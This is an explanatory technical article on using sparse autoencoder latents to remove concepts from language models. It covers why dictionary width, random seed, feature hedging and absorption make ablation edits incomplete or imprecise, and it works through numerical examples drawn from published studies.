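# Choosing how finely to divide learned features when editing a model

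## What it means to edit a model through a learned feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one, usually a language model, to read its internal activity. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Many of these directions have a recognisable subject, such as French text or a person's gender. This suggests that researchers could edit the model by finding the directions that carry an unwanted subject and switching them off while the model runs. The edit succeeds if it removes the subject without changing anything else.

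Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier to predict people's professions from the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Gender perfectly predicted profession in the training data, and the classifier mostly learned gender. On a balanced test set, its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession only 61.9%. A person then inspected the directions that influenced the classifier and switched off those irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that the edit took 55 of the 67 directions inspected. It also reports that switching off 55 at random did not improve accuracy for the group the classifier served worst, so the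 choice of directions mattered.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, layer by layer. After each layer, it holds an activation for each token, which is a list of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers. We can picture the activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

SAEs rest on the working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. An activation is then roughly the sum of the directions for the concepts present, each scaled by the concept's strength. For example, the activation for a French contract has a component along a "French" direction and another along a "legal" direction.

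Researchers usually look for such a direction with a linear probe. They label examples, collect the activations, and fit a classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the coordinates. If the classifier also works on new text, the concept is readable at that layer, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties are linearly readable even in networks with random weights.

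A space of $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another. When a model represents more than $m$ features, which is called superposition, some of their directions must overlap, and a reading along one picks up a little of its neighbours. This works as long as few features are present at once. Shi and colleagues give an example with three directions in a plane, 120° apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength $t$, the readings along the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and discarding the negative readings recovers the feature exactly. If all three are present equally, however, their vectors sum to zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no features.

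Another of their examples places two independent features on a single line, pointing in opposite directions. A rule that discards negative values recovers both almost perfectly once they are rare enough, but the best linear probe explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare they are. A poor probe score after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the concept is gone.

### The sparse autoencoder

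An SAE tries to undo the superposition. It takes an activation $a$ and computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first step, the encoder, turns the activation into a much longer list $f$ in which nearly every entry is zero. The function $\sigma$ does the zeroing; in the simplest version, ReLU, it replaces negative values with zero. The second step, the decoder, rebuilds the activation. Each entry $f_i$ multiplies its own column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, normally an arrow of length one, and the sum of these plus a constant is the reconstruction $\hat a$. Training minimises

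$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1,$$

the squared error plus a penalty on the total size of the entries. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. Later designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK, for instance, keeps the $k$ largest entries and drops the rest.

The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary, and each entry, with its encoder and its direction, is a latent. A dictionary's width is its number of latents. Its L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. For *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and also tested public ones with a million. They give 20 to 200 as the usual range for L0. A dictionary can score well on reconstruction and sparsity without being useful. They observe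 that an infinitely wide dictionary with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each activation its own latent, but people would learn nothing from it.

Much of the literature calls latents "features", which blurs a distinction that matters for editing. A latent is an entry in the dictionary. A feature is a property that the model itself represents. A concept is a human category, the thing that somebody wants to remove. For example, in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) trained a dictionary on Google's gemma-2b-it and wanted to remove the concept of hazardous biology. Latent 9163 in that dictionary fires on text about natural selection, mutation, fitness and adaptation. It only partly overlaps with the concept, and whether the model has a single feature corresponding to either is unknown. The match also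 varies between dictionaries. A wider dictionary may replace a latent with several narrower ones (feature splitting), and a general latent may fail to fire where a more specific one already captures the same property (feature absorption).

### What switching a latent off does

Write $\varepsilon$ for whatever the reconstruction misses. Then every activation is exactly

$$a = \sum_i f_i\,d_i + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon.$$

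Ablating latent $i$ means setting $f_i$ to zero. If everything else stays as it was, the edited activation is

$$a' = a - f_i\,d_i.$$

Ablating a latent subtracts its direction $d_i$, scaled by its activation $f_i$ on the current token. If the latent does not fire on that token, $f_i$ is zero and the ablation changes nothing, even if the text is full of the concept. When the latent does fire, the ablation removes everything that lies along $d_i$, including anything the editor wanted to keep.

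Setting the latent to some other value $g$ gives the general formula $a' = a + (g - f_i)\,d_i$. Partial suppression sets $g$ to a fraction of the original activation $f_i$. *ESSI* (2026), a method for image generators, rescales a small set of latents with a removal strength specific to each concept. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) proposes varying the strength by input, suppressing a latent strongly when its activation falls in a range that only the target concept produces and weakly when other concepts produce similar values.

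Clamping a latent to a negative value removes its contribution and also adds a vector pointing the opposite way. Farrell and colleagues measured the effect on one multiple-choice question about bats and antibiotic resistance. With latent 9163 at zero, gemma-2b-it still gave the correct answer with a probability above 0.99. That probability changed little at −5 and began to fall between −10 and −15. By about −20, the model gave a wrong answer with a probability above 0.99.

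Clamping, like zeroing, does not seem to remove knowledge. A model that had lost the knowledge should guess, but this one was as confident in the wrong answer as it had been in the right one. Farrell and colleagues also tried a control in which the chosen latents determined when to intervene, but the push was along the direction of a random latent. This worked much worse than the real directions on gemma-2-2b-it but just as well on gemma-2b-it, so in the latter model the latents may have served mainly to determine when a large disturbance was applied.

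Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, explicitly built a method on that principle. Whenever any of ten biology latents fired above a threshold, they clamped a different latent, one associated with refusal, to −500. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 58.6% to 27.2%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing, while accuracy on unrelated subjects fell from 57.1% to 53.5%. This may be a good safeguard, but it doesn't subtract biology from the activation.

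Zeroing is a stricter test than steering of whether a set of latents contains a concept. Karvonen and colleagues argue that steering strongly with a few latents can change behaviour even when the concept is spread over many, whereas zeroing removes the concept's influence only if the set includes all of them.

### What the dictionary leaves out

The leftover $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error, which Marks and colleagues put at 1–15% of the variance in their dictionaries. One option is to run the model on the edited reconstruction alone, which discards everything the dictionary failed to capture, on every input. Marks and colleagues severely disrupted the model when they removed the error terms from the main stream of activations between layers. The other option is to add the error back after the edit, so that only the chosen latents change, as the formula $a' = a - f_i\,d_i$ assumes.

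Karvonen and colleagues add the error back when they measure edits with probes, but leave it out in RAVEL because including it often lowered the score by about 0.02. RAVEL tests whether one can change a model's belief about which country Paris is in without changing its belief about the language spoken there. The score probably fell because the error still contained some of the original information about Paris.

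Because the error $\varepsilon$ is added back, any part of the target concept it contains passes through the edit unchanged, and there are good reasons to expect it to contain some. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the error from the activation with a linear map, which would have failed if the error were pure noise. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary, with a smaller share explained for wider and less sparse ones. They take this to mean that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. The predictable part of the error need not consist of recognisable concepts, but a concept the SAE missed would be in that part.

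SAEs are most likely to miss faint concepts. The squared error weighs each part of the activation by its average squared length, so training gains little by capturing a concept that contributes a short vector, even if that vector strongly affects the model's output. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) derives this incentive under idealised assumptions, chiefly that the errors on different concepts are uncorrelated. General-purpose SAEs similarly capture specialised subjects less fully. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), they left more linear structure in their error than SAEs trained on clinical text did for the same model. The penalty on $\lVert f\rVert_1$ also routinely pulls activations below their proper size, so subtracting even a latent that points in exactly the right direction removes slightly too little of the concept.

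### Clean edits, with numbers

An edit is complete to the extent that it removes the whole target concept, and isolated to the extent that it leaves other concepts unchanged. A clean edit is both. Karvonen and colleagues measure these properties with probes. They zero the latents chosen for one concept, then check that the probe for that concept fails and the probes for other concepts do not. Their scores are noisy, and an audit that Shi and colleagues review recommends against using two of them, but the definitions of completeness and isolation do not depend on the scores. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* instead defines an ideal erasure by the model's outputs, as one that changes the model's label on every input that belonged to the target concept and on no other input. This definition is easier to check and also easier to satisfy, since a confident wrong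 answer counts as success.

Suppose activations have two dimensions, with French along $(1, 0)$ and legal language along $(0, 1)$. A French contract has the activation $(4, 6)$. The task is to remove French. This example omits the constant and the error term.

Dictionary A has one latent along each axis, with activations 4 and 6. Ablating the French latent gives

$$(4, 6) - 4\,(1, 0) = (0, 6).$$

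French is gone and legal language is intact.

Dictionary B has those two latents and a third, along $(0.8, 0.6)$, that responds to French legal text. On the same contract the mixed latent has activation 2.5, the French one 2 and the legal one 4.5. These also add up to $(4, 6)$, so the reconstruction is just as perfect. Someone who looks for French, sees the mixed latent firing on French contracts and ablates it gets

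$$(4, 6) - 2.5\,(0.8, 0.6) = (2, 4.5).$$

Half of the French remains, and a quarter of the legal language has gone. Other edits do better on one count and no better, or worse, on the other:

| Dictionary | Edit | French left (of 4) | Legal left (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Zero the French latent | 0 | 6 |
| B | Zero the mixed latent | 2 | 4.5 |
| B | Zero the French latent | 2 | 6 |
| B | Zero both | 0 | 4.5 |
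| B | Clamp the mixed latent to −2.5 | 0 | 3 |

Clamping removes the French, but it also removes half of the legal language, and the value −2.5 happens to suit this one contract. No choice of latents in dictionary B gives a clean edit here.

The training loss does not rule out B. Both dictionaries reconstruct the contract exactly, and the sparsity penalty is $4 + 6 = 10$ for A and $2.5 + 2 + 4.5 = 9$ for B, so B has the lower loss on this input. A penalty on the number of active latents would favor A, which has two to B's three. In a real model, nobody knows the true axes in advance, so anyone who wants to remove a concept has to choose a dictionary and then decide which of its latents to treat as that concept.

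## Why small and large dictionaries divide the same concept differently

The first reported case of feature splitting involved base64, a way of writing binary data, such as an image file, as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a one-layer language model. One dictionary had a single latent for base64 text. A larger one had three: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes plain ASCII characters.

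An editor who wants to remove base64 therefore needs one latent from the smaller dictionary and at least three from the larger. Large dictionaries also contain latents for things that small ones miss entirely, and latents that combine several simpler properties, so finding all the latents a concept split into and switching them off together doesn't account for every difference. Small dictionaries introduce a different distortion.

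### Moving latents from one dictionary to another

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes by transferring latents between them, a method they call stitching. They used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

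For each latent in the larger dictionary of a pair, they looked for the closest decoder direction in the smaller one. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. A latent $i$ counts as novel if

$$\max_j \cos\!\big(d_i^{\text{large}},\, d_j^{\text{small}}\big) < \theta,$$

and otherwise as a reconstruction latent. The threshold $\theta$ was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma.

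The split between novel and reconstruction latents is meant to predict how adding a latent to the smaller dictionary, with no other change, affects reconstruction error. A novel latent should reduce the error because it carries new information, while a reconstruction latent should increase it because it duplicates existing latents, so the stitched dictionary adds the same thing twice. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask report that, for the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, 628 of the 657 novel latents reduced the error and 598 of the 879 reconstruction latents increased it.

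One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latent in the 768-latent dictionary relates to words like "suggest" and "note", and the cosine similarity between the two is only 0.35. On text where the "make sure" latent fires, the smaller dictionary's error rises by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger one's. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller dictionary cut its average error by almost 10%. A small dictionary evidently omits some things and describes others coarsely.

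The number of novel latents is less certain. Bussmann and Leask call their threshold somewhat arbitrary, the similarities form a continuum, and 281 of the supposed duplicates also reduced the error. Gemma also needed a different threshold, which is another reason to be cautious about the exact proportions.

Duplicates can still move between dictionaries if their counterparts move the other way. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents, one from each dictionary, whose similarity exceeded the threshold, then swapped each connected group as a whole. These swaps almost always lowered L0, and most slightly increased the error. They could move gradually from the 768-latent dictionary to one with 12,288 by first adding the novel latents and then swapping the groups.

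Many groups show ordinary splitting, where one latent in the small dictionary corresponds to several in the large one. Bussmann and Leask describe a weekday latent in the 768-latent dictionary that becomes separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the 49,152-latent one. The weekday direction is close to the average of the single-day directions. Ablating the weekday latent should therefore remove what the days have in common but leave much of what distinguishes Monday from Tuesday, which the small dictionary left in its error term.

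Other groups run the opposite way: one latent in the larger dictionary resembles several in the smaller. Splitting can't explain these.

### Why one latent for "blue square" costs less than two

Leask and colleagues use a model that represents three colours and three shapes to explain why small and large dictionaries divide the same concept differently. A small dictionary can cover these with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and two of them fire on any coloured shape. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, and only one fires at a time.

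The sparsity penalty is lower for the nine-latent dictionary than for the six-latent one. Suppose that "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions $b$ and $s$ of length one, so that a blue square has the activation $b + s$. The six-latent dictionary reconstructs it with two activations of 1, for a penalty of 2. The nine-latent dictionary has a latent along $(b+s)/\sqrt{2}$, so it reconstructs the blue square equally perfectly with one activation of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41. The penalty is lower even if colours and shapes are not associated in the data. However, with ten colours and ten shapes, the combined dictionary needs 100 latents and the simple one needs only 20, so composition is a problem of wide dictionaries.

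Now suppose that an editor wants to remove "blue" and leave the shapes alone.

| Dictionary | Latents set to zero | Left of a blue square | Left of a blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six simple latents | "Blue" | Square | Circle |
| Nine combined latents | "Blue square" | Nothing | Blue circle |
| Nine combined latents | All three blue latents | Nothing | Nothing |

An editor using the six-latent dictionary can remove blue cleanly by ablating one latent. In the nine-latent dictionary, the editor must find and zero three latents to remove blue completely, which also deletes the shape of everything blue. No other selection of latents can do better, because none of the nine represents blue alone. The mixed French-legal latent in the earlier worked example combines features in the same way.

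Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that this pressure has no natural stopping point. Whenever two latents fire on the same activation, a single latent pointing at it could reconstruct it equally well with a smaller penalty, just as one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two together. With unlimited width, an optimal dictionary can give each activation its own latent. It can use fewer only where activations lie along the same ray from the constant term $b_{\text{dec}}$, or so close to the constant that ignoring them adds less reconstruction error than the penalty for representing them. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on cross-shaped data, only four ever fired, one for each arm. Activations from text don't lie along so few rays, so we should expect a wider dictionary to keep splitting concepts.

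Dorrell also derives that in an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only when another one does. This rules out a "dog" latent that fires on all dogs alongside a "labrador" latent. Either "dog" splits into breeds, or it stops firing on labradors, which is called absorption. Dorrell tested this on 3,700 latents of a real GPT-2 dictionary, about 14 million pairs, and found no violations on the kind of text used to train the dictionary, but did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on code. Because an optimal dictionary can't contain both latents, the absence of a general "dog" latent doesn't show that the model lacks a general "dog" feature.

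An experiment by Makelov and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review, illustrates the same point more clearly. The data came from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there were exactly two features to find. Yet a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower training loss than the best two-latent dictionary for every penalty weight up to about 7. In GPT-2 Small, the same researchers found that a two-valued property, the position of a name in a sentence, was spread over at least ten latents, each of which fired on a small set of prompts with no apparent theme.

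All of this concerns what the training objective rewards, but training may not reach the optimum. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 fits to synthetic data with a known dictionary. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no fit recovered the whole dictionary or produced the merged latents that theory predicts for nested features. The theory is a good guide to the direction in which width changes a dictionary, but a poorer guide to which latents a particular run will learn.

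### Taking large-dictionary latents apart

If latents in a large dictionary are often compositions, it should be possible to decompose them. Leask and colleagues took the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary and trained a second SAE on them, as if they were activations. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The rugby latent split into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R. The latent for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

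To test whether such lists were informative, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick out the latent from five candidates. The model was right 73% of the time on a sample of 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest match from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

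Ablating the Einstein latent therefore probably also removes some of the "German" and "scientist" features wherever Einstein comes up. That is fine if the aim is to remove everything about Einstein, but the edit is too broad if the aim is to remove only the name and keep the rest of the sentence intelligible to later layers.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the other 45% may well include whatever is specific to Einstein. Shi and colleagues add that the method uses only the dictionary's weights, with no activations or interventions. It shows that the Einstein direction resembles a sum of simpler directions, but nobody has tested whether GPT-2 itself builds its representation of Einstein from those parts.

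### What a narrow dictionary mixes together

Small dictionaries also mix concepts, but by a different mechanism from composition, so they aren't necessarily the safer choice. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traces this mixing to the reconstruction term of the loss. When a dictionary has too few latents to give each feature its own, it can reduce its reconstruction error by adding a little of an untracked feature to a latent that tracks a correlated one.

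A version of their simplest case shows why. Let the parent feature be "HTML link", along $(1, 0)$, and the child feature "link to a stylesheet", along $(0, 1)$. Suppose that 30% of inputs contain only the parent, 10% contain both, and the rest contain neither. The dictionary has a single latent, with direction $d = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, which it uses both to detect and to rebuild. Without a constant or a sparsity penalty, the expected squared error is

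$$E(\theta) = 0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

A latent pointing exactly at the parent has $\theta = 0$ and an error of 0.10. The error reaches its minimum of about 0.07 at $\theta \approx 17°$. At $\theta = 0$ the latent reconstructs ordinary links perfectly but misses the whole stylesheet feature whenever it occurs, and squared error penalizes one large miss more than several small ones. So training tilts the latent towards the child.

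Here is what ablating the tilted latent does, to two decimal places:

| Input | Before | After ablation | After an ideal removal of the parent direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary link | $(1, 0)$ | $(0.08, -0.28)$ | $(0, 0)$ |
| Stylesheet link | $(1, 1)$ | $(-0.19, 0.64)$ | $(0, 1)$ |

On ordinary links, the edit removes most of the parent but also pushes the activation opposite to the stylesheet direction, even though the input has nothing to do with stylesheets. On stylesheet links, it subtracts more than the parent's full contribution and removes more than a third of the child. The edit fails to isolate the parent in both cases, even though the latent's top examples would all look like HTML links.

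Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs on several such cases. With a parent and child feature, a stronger sparsity penalty didn't stop the latent from mixing in the child, because the child never occurs without the parent and so mixing it in doesn't make the latent fire more often. When the features were merely positively correlated, a strong enough penalty removed the mixing. When the features tended to avoid each other, the latent included a negative component of the second feature, and a stronger penalty again didn't help. When the features were independent, the latent didn't mix in the second feature. Since almost every feature of a language model correlates with some others, they expect hedging to be the norm.

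To measure it in real models, they added 64 latents to each trained dictionary and continued training. For comparison, they trained an unextended copy on the same text. If the old latents had represented parts of features that the new latents now captured, the old latents' directions should shift along the new latents' directions by more than chance would explain. On Gemma-2-2B, this happened at every width tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and the effect was much larger at 4,096 latents and below.

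In a case closely resembling the example above, the researchers added a latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to track stylesheets in HTML. Of the old latents, the one that lost the most along the new direction was for "rel", the HTML attribute that web pages use to link to stylesheets, among other things. Before the addition, ablating "rel" would also have removed some of "stylesheet".

Calling it an error when a dictionary merges two features assumes that the model keeps them apart. Shi and colleagues point out that models themselves sometimes merge correlated features, and a dictionary that does the same then describes the model correctly. This matters for interpretation, but less for someone trying to remove one concept and keep the other, because the merging makes that difficult whether it comes from the model or only from the dictionary.

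Narrow and wide dictionaries can both produce mixed latents. A narrow dictionary has too few latents, so mixing reduces its reconstruction error, while a wide one can use its spare latents for mixtures that reduce the sparsity penalty. Changing the width reduces one kind of mixing but increases the other.

### Two dictionaries of the same size

The random seed, like the dictionary's width, affects how a dictionary divides a concept, because it sets the weights from which training starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in the seed, on the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one to maximise the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity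 of at least 0.7 for each.

Two 32,768-latent dictionaries trained with different random seeds on Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their latents. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. For a 131,072-latent dictionary on Llama 3 8B, the shared proportion was only 30%. The threshold for counting latents as shared was a cosine similarity of 0.7, which is lenient because two directions with that similarity are about 46° apart.

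Some of the unshared latents were meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the other dictionary had no similar latent. More training increased the overlap, but greater width reduced it, which is the opposite of what one would expect if wider dictionaries were converging on a fixed list of features.

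Leask and colleagues had found a much higher match rate when they compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, with 94% of latents having a close match. Much of the gap probably comes from the type of SAE. Leask and colleagues used ReLU dictionaries with a penalty on total activation, while Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK and confirmed that the older ReLU type agrees better across seeds. The GPT-2 comparison also used a less demanding test, matching latents on decoder directions alone.

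Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* which latents fail to reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and compared them with other types. A latent counts as stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a match, and unstable if at most 5% do. All the dictionaries below have 16,384 latents. JumpReLU, the third type, learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.

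| Type of SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

In this case, greater stability comes with somewhat worse reconstruction. Longer training didn't eliminate instability in TopK dictionaries, where the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

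The unstable latents matter less than their number suggests. They fire less often than stable ones, and their descriptions more often concern word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to compensate for their less frequent firing, still did far less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

Although some learned directions change from run to run, together they span much the same region of activation space each time, so they are not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data containing 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. For the 20 in the plane, each run found a different set of directions, as two people might choose different axes for the same map.

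A latent that reappears under several seeds is a better candidate for a single ablation than one that doesn't. If every run divides the concept's region differently, the individual latents there depend on the seed, and the whole group is a more sensible target. But a latent that reappears can still mix features, because hedging and composition follow from the training objective and may produce the same mixture under every seed.

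### Is there a right level of detail?

Researchers have drawn three different conclusions about what the model contains. Bricken and colleagues raised the possibility that a wide enough dictionary would find a set of true features. On this view, the finest latents are the real ones, and small dictionaries blur them. Novel latents support this view, since the smallest dictionary missed "make sure" even though it was present in GPT-2's activations. Hedging also supports it, because it becomes less severe as dictionaries get wider.

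But the finest latents include "Einstein", which resembles a sum of simpler directions, and they would include "blue square" even in a model that represented colour and shape separately. "Finest" also has no clear meaning if splitting continues until every direction in the data has its own latent. The seed results are further evidence against this view, because wider dictionaries trained with different seeds overlap less.

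The evidence is mixed on whether coarse latents are the real features and large dictionaries merely combine them. The colour example works this way by construction, and the close match between meta-latents and the latents of small dictionaries is consistent with the idea. But hedging is worst in small dictionaries, so their latents are the least likely to represent single features. Coarse latents also can't be the complete set, because they omit some features altogether and account for only about half of the variance in the directions of a large dictionary.

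Paulo and Belrose prefer a third reading, in which a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a list of what the model uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise choosing the width to suit the task, though they are unsure whether a unique set of basic units exists. The third reading fits the findings best as a claim about dictionaries, because no width tested gives a complete set of indivisible latents, and even at a fixed width the random seed affects which latents are learned.

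Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can miss the correct features even when they exist, so their failure to find them in GPT-2 doesn't show that there are none. Makelov's data had two true features, but a thousand random latents scored better on the objective. The synthetic data in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* had a true dictionary, but 200 attempts failed to find it. There is also some evidence that dictionaries capture something the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable latents largely disappeared, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well.

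The basic units may also be multidimensional rather than single directions. Engels and colleagues, as reviewed by Shi and colleagues, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle within a two-dimensional plane. Each latent can cover only part of such a circle, so a dictionary may divide it among two latents, seven, or more. None of these numbers is the correct one, because the natural unit would be the plane. This interpretation is disputed, because a model that packed together a set of separate but correlated features could produce a similar circle.

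An editor can often proceed without settling the matter, because the concept to be removed determines how finely the features need to be divided. The six-latent dictionary was clearly better for removing "blue". But to remove blue squares and leave blue circles and red squares unchanged, an editor needs only one ablation with the nine combined latents. No choice of latents from the six simple ones works, because zeroing "blue" also changes the blue circles and zeroing "square" also changes the red squares.

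## Why a general latent misses some of its own cases

A dictionary can contain a latent for the exact concept an editor wants to remove, but that latent may not fire on every input where the concept is present. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a latent that fires on most words beginning with S doesn't fire on "short". Ablation subtracts a latent's direction only where the latent fires, so zeroing this one removes first-letter information from the model's representation of those words but leaves its representation of "short" unchanged.

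Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this pattern feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. The general latent ("starts with S") is the parent and the specific one ("short") is the child. The parent latent doesn't fire on the child's cases, and the child latent supplies the parent's direction there. Inspecting the parent latent's strongest examples won't reveal this, because the missed words aren't among them. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for roughly the reverse case, where the children lose their own latents and share one parent direction.

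### How silence lowers the training loss

Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors for a parent feature and a child feature. The child never occurs without the parent, so an activation that contains either of them is $p$ or $p + c$. The obvious dictionary has one latent along $p$ and one along $c$. On $p + c$, both latents fire with activation 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2.

Now move a share $\delta$ of the parent's direction into the child latent, with $\delta$ anywhere from 0 to 1. The two decoder directions become

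$$d_{\text{parent}} = p, \qquad d_{\text{child}} = \frac{c + \delta p}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}},$$

and on $p + c$ the latents fire with activations

$$f_{\text{parent}} = 1 - \delta, \qquad f_{\text{child}} = \sqrt{1+\delta^2}.$$

The reconstruction is $(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$, which is perfect for every $\delta$. On $p$ alone, the parent latent still fires with activation 1 and the child latent stays off, so nothing changes for ordinary cases. The encoder can produce these activations by subtracting $\delta$ times the child's strength from the parent latent's reading. The penalty on a child input is

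$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ grows. Suppose that the parent is present on 25% of inputs, including the 5% that also contain the child:

| Share moved, $\delta$ | Parent latent on $p+c$ | Child latent on $p+c$ | Penalty on $p+c$ | Average penalty per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.27 |

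Full absorption cuts the average penalty by about a tenth without worsening reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues' proof allows decoder directions to grow longer than one, and the penalty on a child input falls from 2 to 1. When the lengths are fixed, as they normally are in SAE training, the penalty still falls, but by less.

This argument compares dictionaries within a single family, so, as Shi and colleagues point out, it doesn't prove that the best dictionary absorbs. For these two features alone, we can prove that it does. If unit-length directions rebuild a vector exactly, without a constant, their activations must add up to at least the vector's length, and full absorption reaches that minimum on both $p$ and $p + c$. But a language model has thousands of features that occur together in varying strengths, and for those the calculation only identifies a change that would lower the loss.

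### A toy dictionary that absorbs

Chanin and colleagues checked whether training produces this solution. They generated data from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each, and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each.

In the next setup, the second feature occurred only alongside the first, still at an overall rate of 5%. The latent for the first feature kept the right direction but stopped firing whenever the second feature was present. The latent for the second feature pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. The other two latents were still perfect. So absorption can occur without superposition or a shortage of latents.

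In that experiment, every feature had a strength of exactly 1. When the researchers let the parent's strength vary, the parent latent no longer switched off completely:

| Parent strength | Child strength | Parent latent's activation | Child latent's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These activations fit the formulas above with $\delta \approx 0.78$. A latent has the same direction on every input, so the child latent adds about 0.78 of the parent each time it fires at this strength, and the parent latent adds whatever is missing. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. For an editor, it's nearly as bad as full absorption, because zeroing the parent latent on the second row's input removes 0.22 of the parent and leaves 0.78, even though the latent was firing.

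Absorption can also happen when the hierarchy isn't strict. In another run, the parent was absent in 5% of the child's occurrences. The parent latent fired at 0.67 when both features were present and at 1.00 when the parent was alone, so the child latent had absorbed about a third of the parent.

Absorption also appeared in a batch TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latent activations per batch of inputs instead of penalizing total activation. When a parent latent is inactive, another latent can activate in its place, which improves the reconstruction.

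### Why an optimal dictionary has no nested latents

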